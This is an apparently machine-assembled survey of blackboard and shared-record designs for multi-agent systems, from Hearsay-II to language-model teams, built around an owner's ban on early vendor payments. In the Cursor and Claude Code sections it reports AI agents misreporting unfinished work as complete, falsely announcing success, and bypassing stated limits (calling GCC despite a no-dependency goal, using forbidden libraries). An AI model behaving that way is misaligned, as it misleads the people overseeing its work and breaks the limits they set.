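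The rating of a waiting task depends on the credibility of the hypotheses that triggered it and the priority of the goals it would serve, so data and goals both affect which task runs next. A goal's priority depends on the credibility of the hypotheses behind it, its level, and its relationships with other goals. Johnson and Hayes-Roth later described the system as reasoning from a goal whenever it could generate one and from data otherwise. That seems to understate how closely the system combines the two, since data affects a task's rating even when the task serves a goal.

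Corkill and colleagues used the design in a program that maps moving vehicles from the signals they give off. In their example, a faint signal comes in and the task of processing it gets a low rating. Work elsewhere then produces a fairly credible vehicle track, which creates a goal to extend the track. The planner works out where signals would have to be for the track to continue, and posts a subgoal for that area with the same priority as the main goal. The faint signal lies in that area, so the planner attaches the subgoal to the waiting task, and the task's rating rises even though the signal is no stronger.

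They tested this on a scene with two tracks close together. The real vehicle gave strong signals at both ends of its track and weak ones in the middle, while a false "ghost" track gave medium-strength signals throughout. The program needed 54 knowledge-source runs to produce the complete correct track without subgoals and 28 with them, because subgoals let it largely avoid combining real and ghost signals. Those combinations looked sensible when the scheduler could assess only the immediate effect of each step.

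The count comes from a single scene, which Corkill and colleagues present as a simple case where subgoals help, and it leaves out the planner's own work. They were only beginning the experiments that would show when subgoals were worth using. There must be scenes where subgoals do harm, because a goal takes its priority from the hypothesis behind it. If the program had first assigned high confidence to a ghost track, the same mechanism would have raised the priority of extending that track.

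Keeping goals apart from hypotheses also let a system describe what it was looking for much more vaguely. Hearsay-II looked for something by posting a guess that it was there, and another knowledge source might then use the guess as real data, so a system had to post such guesses sparingly. A goal could include a range of values or a "don't care" in place of a detail, because no knowledge source would treat it as a finding. Language-model agents that share a file of notes need the same separation. "Batch approved by Friday" might be a target or a report, and an agent that mistakes the target for a report could pay the vendors before the batch is approved.

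Corkill and colleagues also allowed goals to come from outside the system, and a high-level goal posted this way could bias the program towards a particular kind of solution. This is close to what the business owner needs, since the owner could post an aim without reprogramming anything. It would work for "prepare the payment batch", which describes a result, but "pay nothing before I approve" is a limit on actions and does not fit the form of a goal here. A limit has to be able to block an action however highly the system rates it. Giving payments a low priority would not do this, because the scheduler runs whatever has the highest rating, which could be a payment once the other work is finished.

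### When no computer has the whole blackboard

All these designs rely on one place where every specialist can find the goals. The vehicle-mapping program was part of research on networks of computers, each with its own blackboard and its own part of the data. Lesser and Erman had already split Hearsay-II across a small network, with each copy working on part of the same recording. Lesser (1991) describes the general approach, in which the computers exchange partial results as they work and none needs all the information for its own part of the problem. The drawback is that their work may be uncoordinated.

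In the scene with the ghost track, a computer that received only the middle stretch would have weak signals from the real vehicle and stronger ones from the ghost. It would therefore favour local goals that followed the ghost, while its neighbours, with strong signals at either end, would follow the real vehicle. Each computer's choice would be reasonable given its own data, but their goals would conflict. *Coherent Cooperation Among Communicating Problem Solvers* (Durfee, Lesser and Corkill, 1987) identifies this limited view of the overall task as one reason coherent teamwork is especially hard.

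An early remedy was to give the network a fixed organisation, with information about how the computers should divide the work. *Using Partial Global Plans to Coordinate Distributed Problem Solvers* (Durfee and Lesser, 1987) describes partial global planning, which lets the division change during the job. The computers tell one another their current plans and combine these local plans into partial global plans that specify how their actions fit together. In the ghost scene, a neighbour's plan to extend its strong track into the middle stretch would give the middle computer a reason to process the weak signals first.

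Local plans keep changing as data arrive, and an agent that revised the joint plan after every change might spend much of its time on coordination. In *Predictability Versus Responsiveness*, Durfee and Lesser therefore have each agent decide whether a change justifies reworking the joint plan. Continuing with a slightly outdated plan sometimes takes less effort, because the other agents can then predict what the agent will do. Their experiments in a simulated network show that the balance between predictability and responsiveness affects how the agents behave.

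This trade-off is reasonable for dividing up signals, but not for the owner's limit on payments. The network also loses part of the benefit BB1 gained by making goals readable. A person can find and correct a mistaken goal in one place on a single control blackboard. In a network of separate blackboards, several computers' local plans, and the joint plans built from them, may already be based on the mistaken goal, and the correction has to reach them all.

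## Message pools and blackboards for language-model agents

The programmers of the classic blackboard systems had to decide in advance what an entry could look like, such as a word with a rating or a goal with a range of values. Language models read and write ordinary text, so an entry can now be a whole requirements document, an objection to another agent's arithmetic, or an owner's ban on payments. This saves a lot of programming, but it also removes much of the structure that let Hearsay-II cope with wrong entries.

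### A pool of documents

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated software company with five agents: a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a tester. The agents work in that order and communicate through documents and diagrams in fixed formats. Hong and colleagues preferred documents to conversation because several rounds of talk can distort the original information, as in the game of telephone.

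In MetaGPT, each agent publishes its documents to a message pool that all the agents share. An agent subscribes to the kinds of message relevant to its role and starts work once it has everything its task depends on. The architect, for instance, mainly follows the requirements document and has little use for the tester's output. Agents can also look up anything else in the pool. MetaGPT needs no control unit because its designers fixed the order of work in advance.

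In the published demonstration, the requirements document specifies a colour meter that outputs RGB (red, green and blue) values when it moves. The product manager turns this into goals, including updating the values in real time. The architect decides to capture the screen, read the pixel under the mouse and refresh the values continuously, and lists four files to write. The project manager makes each file a task. But the one code file in the demonstration only lets the user pick a colour in a dialog box and stores the choice. The tester checks that the stored colour starts as black and can be changed.

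The real-time values may be in one of the other files. There is a stranger gap at the start, between the user's command to write a program for drawing an image and the finished product, which is called "Drawing App". Hong and colleagues probably combined material from two projects, so the demonstration is not evidence that MetaGPT's agents lost a requirement.

It still helps show who could have noticed such a mistake. Only the product manager normally works from the user's command. The architect gets the product manager's version of that command, and the project manager gets the architect's design. The engineer receives a list of files and functions, and goes back to the requirements document when the code fails. The tester starts from the code. If the product manager really had turned a drawing program into a colour meter, every later document could have been consistent and every test could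 have passed.

This is easy to fix in a message pool by keeping the user's words as a message and subscribing every role to it. But someone has to set this up deliberately, because roles otherwise subscribe only to messages that seem relevant to them. In the vendor job, an agent that issues payments would naturally subscribe to finished batches and might never receive the owner's instruction to wait.

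On seven software tasks, MetaGPT's programs scored 3.75 out of 4 for running properly, compared with 2.25 for ChatDev, whose agents hold conversations. MetaGPT's programs needed an average of 0.83 manual corrections instead of 2.5, but took 31,255 tokens instead of 19,292. The two systems differ in so many ways that how much the message pool contributed to the improvement is unknown. Hong and colleagues tested MetaGPT without some of its roles and without the step of running the code, but not without the pool.

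### How LbMAS works

In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, Han and Zhang (2025) explicitly return to the blackboard design, including its control unit. Their system, LbMAS, answers exam-style questions. A language model reads the question and proposes one to three experts who might help. These join five permanent agents: a planner, a critic, a conflict-resolver, a cleaner and a decider. The system randomly assigns each agent one of two models, Llama 3.1 70B or Qwen 2.5 72B.

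The system then repeats a short loop:

1. The control unit, also a language model, reads the question, the board and a description of each agent, and chooses which agents to run.
2. Each chosen agent reads the question and the whole board, and appends a message. Agents later in the list can also read what the earlier ones have just written.
3. If the decider is among them and finds enough on the board, it gives the final answer and the loop ends. Otherwise another round begins, up to a maximum of four.

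The alternative to the decider is a vote. Every agent gives an answer, and each answer *aᵢ* gets a score for its similarity to all the others:

*V*(*aᵢ*) = Σ*ⱼ*≠*ᵢ* sim(*aᵢ*, *aⱼ*)

The answer with the highest score wins. If identical answers count as 1 and different ones as 0, this is ordinary majority voting. With three votes for B and one for C, each B answer scores 2 because it matches two others, and C scores 0. The decider and the vote did almost equally well, averaging 81.68% and 81.65% over six tests.

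The critic lists messages it considers wrong and explains why. The conflict-resolver names agents whose messages contradict each other, and those agents can argue in a private part of the board before posting new messages. The cleaner lists messages it considers useless or redundant, and the system removes them, whoever wrote them. LbMAS agents have no memory apart from the board, so even the agent that wrote a deleted message can no longer read it.

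Han and Zhang also tried having the cleaner mark redundant messages instead of deleting them. Accuracy fell slightly on all three tests, by nine questions out of 1,140 on MMLU (general knowledge), one out of 198 on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and eight out of 500 on MATH. These drops only weakly support deletion. Changing the maximum number of rounds moved the MATH score between 71.6% and 74.8%, so differences of this size could easily be chance.

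A wrong deletion does little harm in an exam question, because the agents can work out the missing step again. In the vendor job, because the agents are busy with other suppliers, a cleaner might remove a note that one supplier's invoice is in dispute, and the agents could not recover that fact by reasoning.

The cleaner cannot remove the question, because LbMAS puts its full text into every agent's prompt, including the control unit's, on every turn. This protects a short, unchanging goal better than posting it on the board would, since no agent can edit it or forget to look it up.

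### What LbMAS gained

| System | Average of six tests (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Qwen model, reasoning step by step | 80.09 | 44.94 | 76.4 |
| Chateval, in which agents debate | 80.56 | 51.26 | 70.2 |
| LbMAS | 81.68 | 54.04 | 72.8 |

LbMAS scored about one point higher on average than Chateval, the best of the other multi-agent systems in this comparison, and 1.6 points higher than the single Qwen model. Nearly all of the lead over Qwen comes from GPQA-Diamond, the smallest of the six tests. Without it, LbMAS averages 87.2% and Qwen averages 87.1%.

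On MATH, the single model scored higher than LbMAS. This may be partly because LbMAS used a random mixture of models, and Llama is much weaker at mathematics. With Qwen in every role, LbMAS scored 78.6%, about two points more than Qwen alone. With Llama in every role, it scored 58.4%, about four points less than Llama alone.

The comparison includes a majority vote, which averaged just 60.64%. On MATH it scored 36.0%, between the 26.0% and 40.2% that the two models scored when they answered without reasoning step by step, so the vote appears to have been taken among answers of that kind. A vote among several step-by-step answers from Qwen would have been a much harder test for LbMAS, but Han and Zhang do not report one.

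LbMAS used 4.72 million tokens on the 500 MATH problems, and Chateval used 5.45 million. AFlow used 16.7 million, but most of those went on a one-time search for a good way to organise its agents. Answering the questions took 2.08 million, less than half of what LbMAS used. Han and Zhang give no token count for the single Qwen model, which scored higher than every system in the cost comparison.

They also removed the control unit from LbMAS and let each agent decide for itself whether to respond to the board. Token use rose from 4.7 to 13.9 million on MATH and from 5.1 to 18.8 million on MMLU, while accuracy changed by at most half a point on three tests. In Hearsay-II, by contrast, choosing the next step well had reduced errors as well as computing time.

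### A board for requests

*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a blackboard system for a task in which no single agent could read all the material. A user asks a question about a large, loosely organised collection of files without saying which files contain the answer. A language model sorts the files into groups by file name, and each group gets its own agent, which studies a sample of the files before any question arrives. Another agent can search the web.

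The main agent has up to ten steps to write a program that answers the question. When it needs data, it posts a request describing what it is looking for, such as likely column names, without addressing a particular helper. Each helper decides whether it can contribute. In one example, three of the eight helpers replied, and together they found every file the question required.

The replies go to a separate board that only the main agent can read, because Salemi and colleagues did not want the helpers to influence one another. Unlike the specialists in Hearsay-II, who constantly built on each other's entries, a helper here cannot correct another helper's mistake. It also responds to a request in the main agent's words, so it learns of a limit set by the user only if the main agent includes it. The main agent thus relays the goal to the helpers in one step, and the board is a way to find the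 right recipient.

The most useful baseline has the same main agent and helpers, but the main agent assigns work to helpers by name. Another baseline retrieves five files with a similarity search. These are the average scores over three sets of questions:

| Model | Requests on a board (%) | Assigned work (%) | Retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 7.90 | 5.03 | 3.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.54 | 14.49 | 14.52 |
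| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.53 | 24.01 | 18.51 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 31.43 | 27.63 | 23.00 |

Salemi and colleagues report relative gains of 13 to 57% over the best baseline. The 57% gain, with Qwen3-Coder, is less than three percentage points. I put more weight on the gain of about four percentage points with the two strongest models.

 

The board helped most where the collection was large. On astronomy questions, with 1,556 files to choose from, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17.95% with the board, up from 8.47% when a main agent assigned the work. This is probably because a main agent that has never seen the files cannot easily judge which helper to ask. On legal questions, however, the board was worse than assignment at finding the right files.

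In a sample of 50 questions, the board cost 1.8 times as much per question as assignment and took about the same time. Salemi and colleagues did not test giving the assigning agent the same budget, which it could have used, for example, to ask a second helper.

### Tests at equal cost and on current models

A team that spends more than a single agent should do somewhat better even if its members never communicate, simply because it makes more attempts. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, designed a test that allows for this. If a team uses *k* tokens and one independent agent uses *c*₁ on average, the team's budget would pay for *n* = *k*/*c*₁ independent agents. They compare the team with one agent, with a majority vote of *n* agents, and with the chance that at least one of the *n* agents is right. If an agent answers a question correctly with probability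 *p*, that chance is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

For example, if *p* is 0.4 and the team costs as much to run as three agents, the result is 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78. Even a perfect judge choosing among three independent answers could not do better on average, so a team that scores higher on average must have reached some correct answers by exchanging information.

He and colleagues tested several ways of organising a team, including message boards. When all the agents had the same information, existing methods did not beat a majority vote with the same budget. When each agent held different facts, teams that forwarded those facts beat even the perfect judge, by about a third with a Qwen model of 27 billion parameters. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) also reports better results for single agents at equal budgets. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a requested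 budget of 1,000 thinking tokens, a single agent got 55.1% of questions right and a sequential multi-agent system got 50.7%.

These findings help to explain the earlier results. Every LbMAS agent has the whole question, so the board gives them little new information. In the data-discovery system, each helper has files that the others have not seen. The vendor job is more like the data-discovery system if different agents hold the invoices, purchase orders and delivery records.

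In the overview of their method, He and colleagues describe evidence as helpful and arguments as misleading. The method includes one board that accepts only facts and another where an agent may post its analysis only after reading every fact. For the vendor job, agents would post the delivery record before any of them posted an opinion that the delivery looks fine.

Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, tested a shared record on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They point out that LbMAS and the data-discovery board still depend on a control agent, but their own system, DeLM, has none. Agents take tasks from a common queue and post short findings to an append-only log. An agent that finds a fault in an earlier result adds an entry describing when the fault occurs. Before submitting, each agent works out its checks from the original task,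 not from other agents' summaries.

On ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, two DeLM agents running GPT-6 Astra averaged 85.0%, compared with 71.7% for a single agent. They finished 1.5 times as fast but cost about 50% more per task. With Claude Opus 5.5, two DeLM agents averaged 93.3%, compared with 81.7% for a single agent. They finished 2.0 times as fast and cost slightly less per task.

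Mao and colleagues then replaced the shared log with direct messages between the agents. With GPT-6 Astra, accuracy fell by only 3.0 points and stayed about ten points above the single agent's. But the speed advantage almost disappeared with both models. So the log seems to have saved time more than it improved accuracy, and most of the accuracy gain must have another source. The three-point drop is also uncertain, because the test used only ten tasks and DeLM's score varied a good deal over three runs.

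Accuracy on these tasks was three to four points lower with four agents than with two. Each agent built less of its own solution and took more from the others, so one faulty component could spoil several submissions.

### What became of levels, ratings and the scheduler

Most language-model systems keep only part of Hearsay-II's structure:

| System | Kinds of entry | Ratings | What decides who acts next |
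|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-II | Levels from sound segments to phrases | On every hypothesis | A scheduler that ranks all waiting actions |
| MetaGPT | A document format for each role | None | A fixed order of roles |
| LbMAS | Free text | None | A language model, once per round |
| Data-discovery board | Requests and replies | None | Helpers volunteer |
| DeLM | Findings, failures and completed tasks | None, but findings cite evidence | Agents claim tasks |
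| ARIADNE | Four boards for different content | On strategies and draft programs | A tree search guided by scores |

ARIADNE (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system built for programming contests, is the closest to the classic blackboard design. Its four boards hold a description of the problem, rival strategies, tests and failures, and possible repairs. Each strategy has a weight that changes as test results come in. Each draft program's score is based 60% on correctness, 20% on speed and 20% on code quality.

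The scheduler uses Monte Carlo tree search, which treats each draft as a branch that further work can extend. To choose among the drafts *u* that came from an earlier draft *v*, it calculates

UCB(*u*) = *X̄*(*u*) + *C* √(ln(*N*(*v*) + 1) / *N*(*u*))

*X̄*(*u*) is the average score found along that branch so far, and *N* counts how often the search has visited a draft. The second term is large for drafts that the search has rarely visited, and the constant *C* sets the term's weight. The search therefore mostly works on promising drafts but sometimes goes back to a neglected one, much as Hearsay-II could return to a weak hypothesis.

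Wei and colleagues compared this scheduler with simpler ones using the same board and budget. It solved 46.7% of the 165 CodeContests problems, while a greedy scheduler that always took the best-looking next step solved 36.4%. It also beat the greedy scheduler on three other problem sets. They used older models such as GPT-4o, and stronger models may depend less on the search.

Scheduling improved accuracy in ARIADNE but not in LbMAS, probably because ARIADNE's ratings were better. ARIADNE runs each draft on test cases, so a high score reflects what the program does. LbMAS's control unit relies only on the agents' own statements. Hearsay-II's scheduler also depended on good ratings.

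However, ARIADNE is vulnerable to omissions in its first step, which converts the contest problem into a structured list of constraints and edge cases. The other agents treat that list as the reference, so if it leaves out a constraint, the tests based on it will probably miss the constraint too. *Towards Faithful Sentimental Image Captioning via Evidence-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a safer design, in which the original inputs stay on the board unchanged and agents update only the other fields.

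Some systems use the term "blackboard" but keep little of the original architecture. In *AgentsCAD* (2026), which adapts designs for 3D printing, the blackboard is a shared record that agents read and write in a fixed order of phases, without opportunistic scheduling.

Systems that still rate entries may use the ratings differently. In the sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, each entry records its author, the time and a confidence value, and when two entries conflict, the code keeps the one with higher confidence. Hearsay-II would have kept both and chosen between them as further evidence arrived. The sample code also sets confidence to 1.0 by default, so an entry from an agent that gave no confidence value overrides one from an agent that reported 0.8.

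A board that is just a growing text has a more basic problem, which is the amount of reading. Suppose the agents write *m* messages of *L* tokens each, and every agent reads the whole board before it writes. The total reading is then

*L* × *m*(*m* − 1) / 2

If agents read all earlier messages before writing a new one, ten messages of 200 tokens each require 9,000 tokens of reading, and forty require 156,000. Hearsay-II avoided this because each specialist responded only to certain kinds of change. DeLM shows an agent only what is new since its last read, and the log stayed below 15,000 tokens on average. A fixed format can also help. In the tests for *PatchBoard* (2026), a plain board cost much more per solved task than one with a fixed format.

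Plain text also lacks Hearsay-II's links between entries. If a critic rejects a message in LbMAS, the board doesn't show which later messages relied on it, so an agent has to read through them to find out. Any shared log of agents' proposals and commitments, as in *Terrarium* (2025), has the same problem unless each entry cites the ones it depends on.

In return, text can express limits that Corkill and colleagues' goal entries could not. Any language-model agent can read the sentence "pay nothing before I approve" on a board. But in an unstructured log, that sentence is mixed in with the agents' own plans and summaries, and an agent's mistaken note that the owner has approved the batch would look much like the owner's real approval.

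## Shared plans and task files in large teams of coding agents

Teams of coding agents can avoid some of this confusion by splitting the shared record into parts. The plan goes in one file, the list of jobs in another, and the finished work in a code repository, which keeps old versions of every file. Designers of teams with hundreds of agents also have to decide how much of the plan an agent doing one small job should read, and they disagree about this.

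### What a task file contains

*MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a team of agents for mathematical research in which each task has an ID, a description, an owner and a status. Automated checks ensure that every pending task has an owner and that the cause of any blockage can be traced. The designers also wanted to prevent agents from using vague language to invent progress. The status field requires an agent to be specific, but the agent can still set the wrong status.

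Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, also records which tasks must wait for others. A list of this kind for the vendor job might look like this:

| ID | Task | Owner | Status | Waits for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match invoices with purchase orders | Agent A | Completed | – |
| 2 | Check delivery records | Agent B | In progress | – |
| 3 | Draft the payment batch | None | Pending | 1 and 2 |
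| 4 | Issue the payments | None | Pending | 3 |

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains how a team works through its list:

1. The lead agent breaks the job into tasks, and either assigns them or leaves them open.
2. A teammate that has finished its last task claims the next open one that isn't waiting for another. A file lock stops two teammates from claiming the same task.
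3. The teammate does the task in its own context window, and can message the others as it works.
4. It marks the task as completed, and the software unblocks any task that was waiting for it.

A developer can add a check that stops an agent from marking a task as finished, for instance if a test fails. Without such a check, the list's accuracy depends entirely on the agents. Anthropic warns that teammates sometimes fail to mark tasks as finished, which holds up dependent tasks, and that the lead sometimes decides too early that the team has finished.

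In the vendor list, completing task 3 unblocks task 4, so an agent could claim the payment task as soon as the draft exists. The list includes every task but not the owner's limit. Somebody could add a task called "Owner approves the batch" between tasks 3 and 4, but an agent could mark it completed like any other task.

The limit therefore has to reach the agents in another way. Each new teammate loads the project's file of standing instructions and a prompt from the lead, but not the lead's conversation with the user. If the owner mentioned the ban on payments only in that conversation, a teammate depends on the lead to repeat it.

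Anthropic still labels agent teams experimental and leaves them off by default. According to its *Tools reference*, ordinary sessions with Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and later models omit the task-list tools unless the user asks for them, while background sessions and the web version still include them. Anthropic explains that these models can keep track of a long job without a written checklist, and that the tools take up context. Without the tools, teammates have no shared list and coordinate through messages. Working without a written checklist may suit an agent tracking its own steps, but it leaves teammates unable to look up those steps.

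### Ledgers and saved plans

*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier Microsoft design that kept two shared records, called ledgers. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, directs four others: one browses the web, one reads files, one writes code and one runs it. The task ledger holds known facts, facts to look up, facts to work out, educated guesses, and a plan in ordinary language. Keeping the guesses separate lets agents fall back on them when stuck without mistaking them for facts.

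Before every step, the Orchestrator records in the progress ledger whether the request is satisfied, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction that agent should get. A counter goes up when the team is looping or stuck. Once the counter passes two, the Orchestrator considers what went wrong, updates the facts and guesses, and revises the plan. All the agents then clear their contexts. *AgentX* (2025), which ran Magentic-One alongside its own system, notes that every agent gets the fact sheet and the plan.

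The task ledger has no heading for limits on what the team may do. The Orchestrator could list "the owner has not approved payment" as a known fact, but it would have to recognise that this fact is a limit.

When Fourney and colleagues replaced the Orchestrator with a simpler one that had no ledgers, performance fell by 31% on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. The simpler one also didn't plan, detect loops or give the other agents explicit instructions, so the lack of ledgers may account for only part of the drop. The test used GPT-4o, and current models may need less of this support.

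Microsoft's later *Magentic-UI* (2025) keeps the progress ledger but has the user and the Orchestrator agree on a plan before work starts. The user must also approve any new plan, so the business owner could notice that a revised plan pays the vendors too early.

Anthropic's 2025 research system used a saved plan in a simpler way. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that the lead agent wrote its plan to memory at the start because the software would cut off its context beyond 200,000 tokens. Context windows are now about five times that size, but a long job can still fill one. The saved plan was mainly for the lead agent's own later use. Willison also quotes the company as saying that agents in early versions distracted each other with excessive updates.

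### Sixteen agents with the same prompt

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which sixteen agents worked on one repository with no lead agent. At the start of each agent's session, Carlini's software loaded the same prompt from a file. The prompt contained the whole goal, so no agent had to rely on another's account of it.

To claim a task, an agent saves a small text file, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", in a folder called "current_tasks". If two agents claim the same task, Git, the program that manages the repository, makes the second one choose another. The agent works on its own copy of the code, merges in the others' changes, uploads the result and deletes its claim file. The software then starts a new session with an empty context. Because that session has only the prompt and the repository to work from, Carlini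 told the agents to update their progress files often. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches.

The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. It can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

The method worked well while there were many separate failing tests, because each agent could pick a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large job, and all the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. They all had the goal but no way to divide the work until Carlini added a new test. It compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler, so different agents found bugs in different files.

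Giving every agent the goal didn't ensure that the team met all of it either. Carlini wanted a compiler with no dependencies. One step in starting Linux needs 16-bit code that fits into 32 kilobytes, but the agents' compiler could only produce code of more than 60 kilobytes. The agents couldn't get Linux to start without a dependency, so their compiler calls GCC for that step, which Carlini describes as cheating.

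### Cursor's shared coordination file

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried to have agents write a web browser from scratch. Lin, the engineer who ran the experiments, describes them in *Towards self-driving codebases*. Lin started with one agent running Claude Opus 4.5. It lost track of its plan and kept announcing success when it was far from finished. Lin then had an agent map out how parts of the work depended on each other, and manually started a separate agent on each part. This produced more code, but the results weren't much better, and the agents couldn't communicate.

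Next, several agents of equal rank shared one file. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock on the file stopped two agents from writing at once.

The agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it, tried to take it when they already had it, or changed the file without it. More prompting didn't help. Even when the lock worked, agents spent most of their time waiting for it. Twenty agents did only as much work as one to three would have. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, an earlier account by Lin, gives the figure as two or three.

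Cursor then replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control, which rejects a write if the file has changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and reduced the overhead, but the agents still avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes instead. No agent took responsibility for a complex feature or for the project as a whole, and work continued for long periods without progress.

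Lin blames the lack of hierarchy, but Carlini's agents had none either and produced a working compiler. They claimed tasks with separate files, so claiming one task didn't hold up an agent claiming another. They also had a newer model, Opus 4.6, and large test suites that showed what was still broken. Agents without a hierarchy may therefore need a good external measure of progress more than a manager, though neither account includes a test that would settle the question.

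### Planners, workers and one written report

In Cursor's next version, a planner wrote the plan, an executor was responsible for carrying it out, workers did the tasks, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This design solved many of the coordination problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker. Because the planner wrote the whole plan before work began, some agents also went in unhelpful directions until the round ended.

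Lin therefore merged the planner into the executor and later removed the judge. The executor now had to plan, research, start tasks, check on workers, review code, edit it, merge the results and decide when the job was finished. It started pausing at random, doing the workers' tasks itself and reporting unfinished work as complete. Lin concluded that the executor had too many jobs at once.

The final design divides the responsibility again:

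| Role | What it is responsible for | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Root planner | The user's entire instructions | Tasks, and subplanners for parts of the work |
| Subplanner | One slice of the work | Tasks, and further subplanners if the slice is large |
| Worker | One task | Code, and one written report |

Planners write no code. Workers have no view of the wider project and don't communicate with each other. Each works on its own copy of the repository. When a worker finishes, the system sends its report, which Lin calls a handoff, to the planner that requested the task. The report covers what the worker did, any departures from the task, and its concerns and findings. A planner that had finished can start again when a report arrives.

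In the vendor job, a worker matching invoices might discover that a supplier disputes one. It would put this in its report, and the planner could then create a task to hold that payment. The other workers would learn of the dispute only if a planner decided they needed to know.

At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour, and it made 10 million tool calls in a week without human intervention. Lin told Willison (2026), in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, with about 300 on each machine. He also said that people could stop a run after it had started but could not steer it. An owner who withdrew approval halfway through would have to shut down the whole job.

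The system was fast partly because it tolerated errors. When Cursor required every commit to be correct, one typo could stop the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor also removed an agent that checked and merged everyone's changes, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. The final system allowed a small, steady rate of errors, and Lin says such a system needs a last pass to repair the code before release. Tolerating errors is sensible for code that agents can fix an hour later, but a payment to the wrong vendor is much harder to undo.

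The browser was a test project, and Lin did not expect clean code. When Cursor first announced it, its automated checks were failing and there were no build instructions. A few days later, Willison built it and found that it displayed real pages mostly correctly, with obvious glitches (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). Within two weeks of the announcement, a sceptical programmer had used a single agent to write another browser in three days. It had 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million in Cursor's (Willison, *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, 2026). The two projects probably differ in how much of a browser they implement, but the comparison is a reason not to measure progress by commits or lines of code.

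Lin's account is also a developer's history, without controlled comparisons. Cursor changed models as well as designs, moving from Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which Lin found better at following instructions over a long job. Some of the improvement seen with a new design may therefore have come from a new model.

### Keeping agents on course for a week

Cursor took several measures to stop agents from drifting. Each agent kept its working notes in a scratchpad file, which it had to rewrite frequently instead of adding to the end. Rewriting removes old decisions that an agent might otherwise follow instead of the current ones.

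But rewriting, like compaction, can remove things that still matter, such as the ban on payments. Keeping the owner's words in a separate file that the agents don't rewrite would avoid this.

The agents also summarised their contexts automatically when they reached the length limit. Their standing prompts reminded them to check whether their work still served the goal, and encouraged them to change direction or question an assumption at any time. That encouragement is useful when a plan has gone wrong, but agents shouldn't treat a limit set by the user as an assumption they can drop.

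In January, Lin also described fresh starts, in which each new round of work began with new contexts, and still considered them necessary from time to time to counter drift and tunnel vision. Magentic-One cleared its agents' contexts after each change of plan, and Carlini's software did the same after each session. A fresh start removes a mistaken line of thought only if the files don't also contain it. Otherwise the new agent may continue it, as several models did in Menon and colleagues' trading experiments.

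Lin reports no measurements of how much each of these measures helped.

### Vague instructions at scale

Cursor first told the agents to implement the web's technical standards and fix bugs. These instructions were so vague that the agents spent their time on obscure, rarely used features. Lin had also assumed that the browser should run at a reasonable speed, but the agents paid little attention to speed until the instructions mentioned it and the system imposed time limits. Lin also attributes the architecture of the first simple version, which couldn't grow into a full browser, to the original specification.

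A single programmer working with one agent would notice such problems within the hour and correct them. This system had far more time and computing power to follow the same instructions. In Lin's words, this "amplifies everything, including suboptimal and unclear instructions."

The agents building the browser, for example, had been told to work "from scratch", but they still included several existing libraries, including one for page layout. Lin told Willison that the instructions had never specified which parts the agents should write themselves. One agent added an existing JavaScript engine as a stopgap while others were still writing the team's own. Explicitly listing the forbidden libraries in a later run corrected the problem.

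Lin found that constraints worked better than instructions. For example, "No TODOs, no partial implementations" had more effect than a reminder to finish the work. Lin also warns that a model given a list of specific tasks gives less weight to anything not on it. Both observations suggest that the business owner should state the ban on payments as a separate rule.

### Should workers know the overall goal?

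In *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026), Lin argues for keeping workers unaware of the overall task. A large task is like a tree, with the goal at the root and small pieces of work at the leaves. A single agent has to keep the goal, its current position and the details of one leaf in its context at once, which Lin thinks is why single agents drift on long jobs. Dividing the tree between planners and workers keeps code out of the planners' contexts and lets each worker use its entire context for one task. Lin suspects that this matters more than working in parallel.

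In *Claude Code Swarms*, the programmer Osmani makes a similar argument about small teams. Osmani says that an agent that tests software reasons better when its context contains the tests than when it contains a three-hour planning discussion, but that this works only if the tasks are well defined.

Narrow tasks can also be much cheaper, because a cheaper model can often follow precise instructions once a strong model has written them. Cursor had its agents rebuild the SQLite database from its 835-page manual. The workers alone cost $9,373 when GPT-5.5 did both the planning and the work, but $411 when Opus 4.8 planned and a cheaper model, Composer 2.5, did the work. Lin describes the results as similar in quality.

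The main argument for giving every agent the goal is that planners make mistakes too, and a worker that has never read the owner's request can't catch them. Each extra layer of planners is another chance to lose a limit. If each planner passed a limit on 95% of the time, a worker four steps from the owner would receive it only about 81% of the time. Lin acknowledges the general problem by comparing the system to a compiler, which also translates a goal into small steps. A team of agents will probably preserve the meaning at each step, but unlike a compiler, it isn't guaranteed to.

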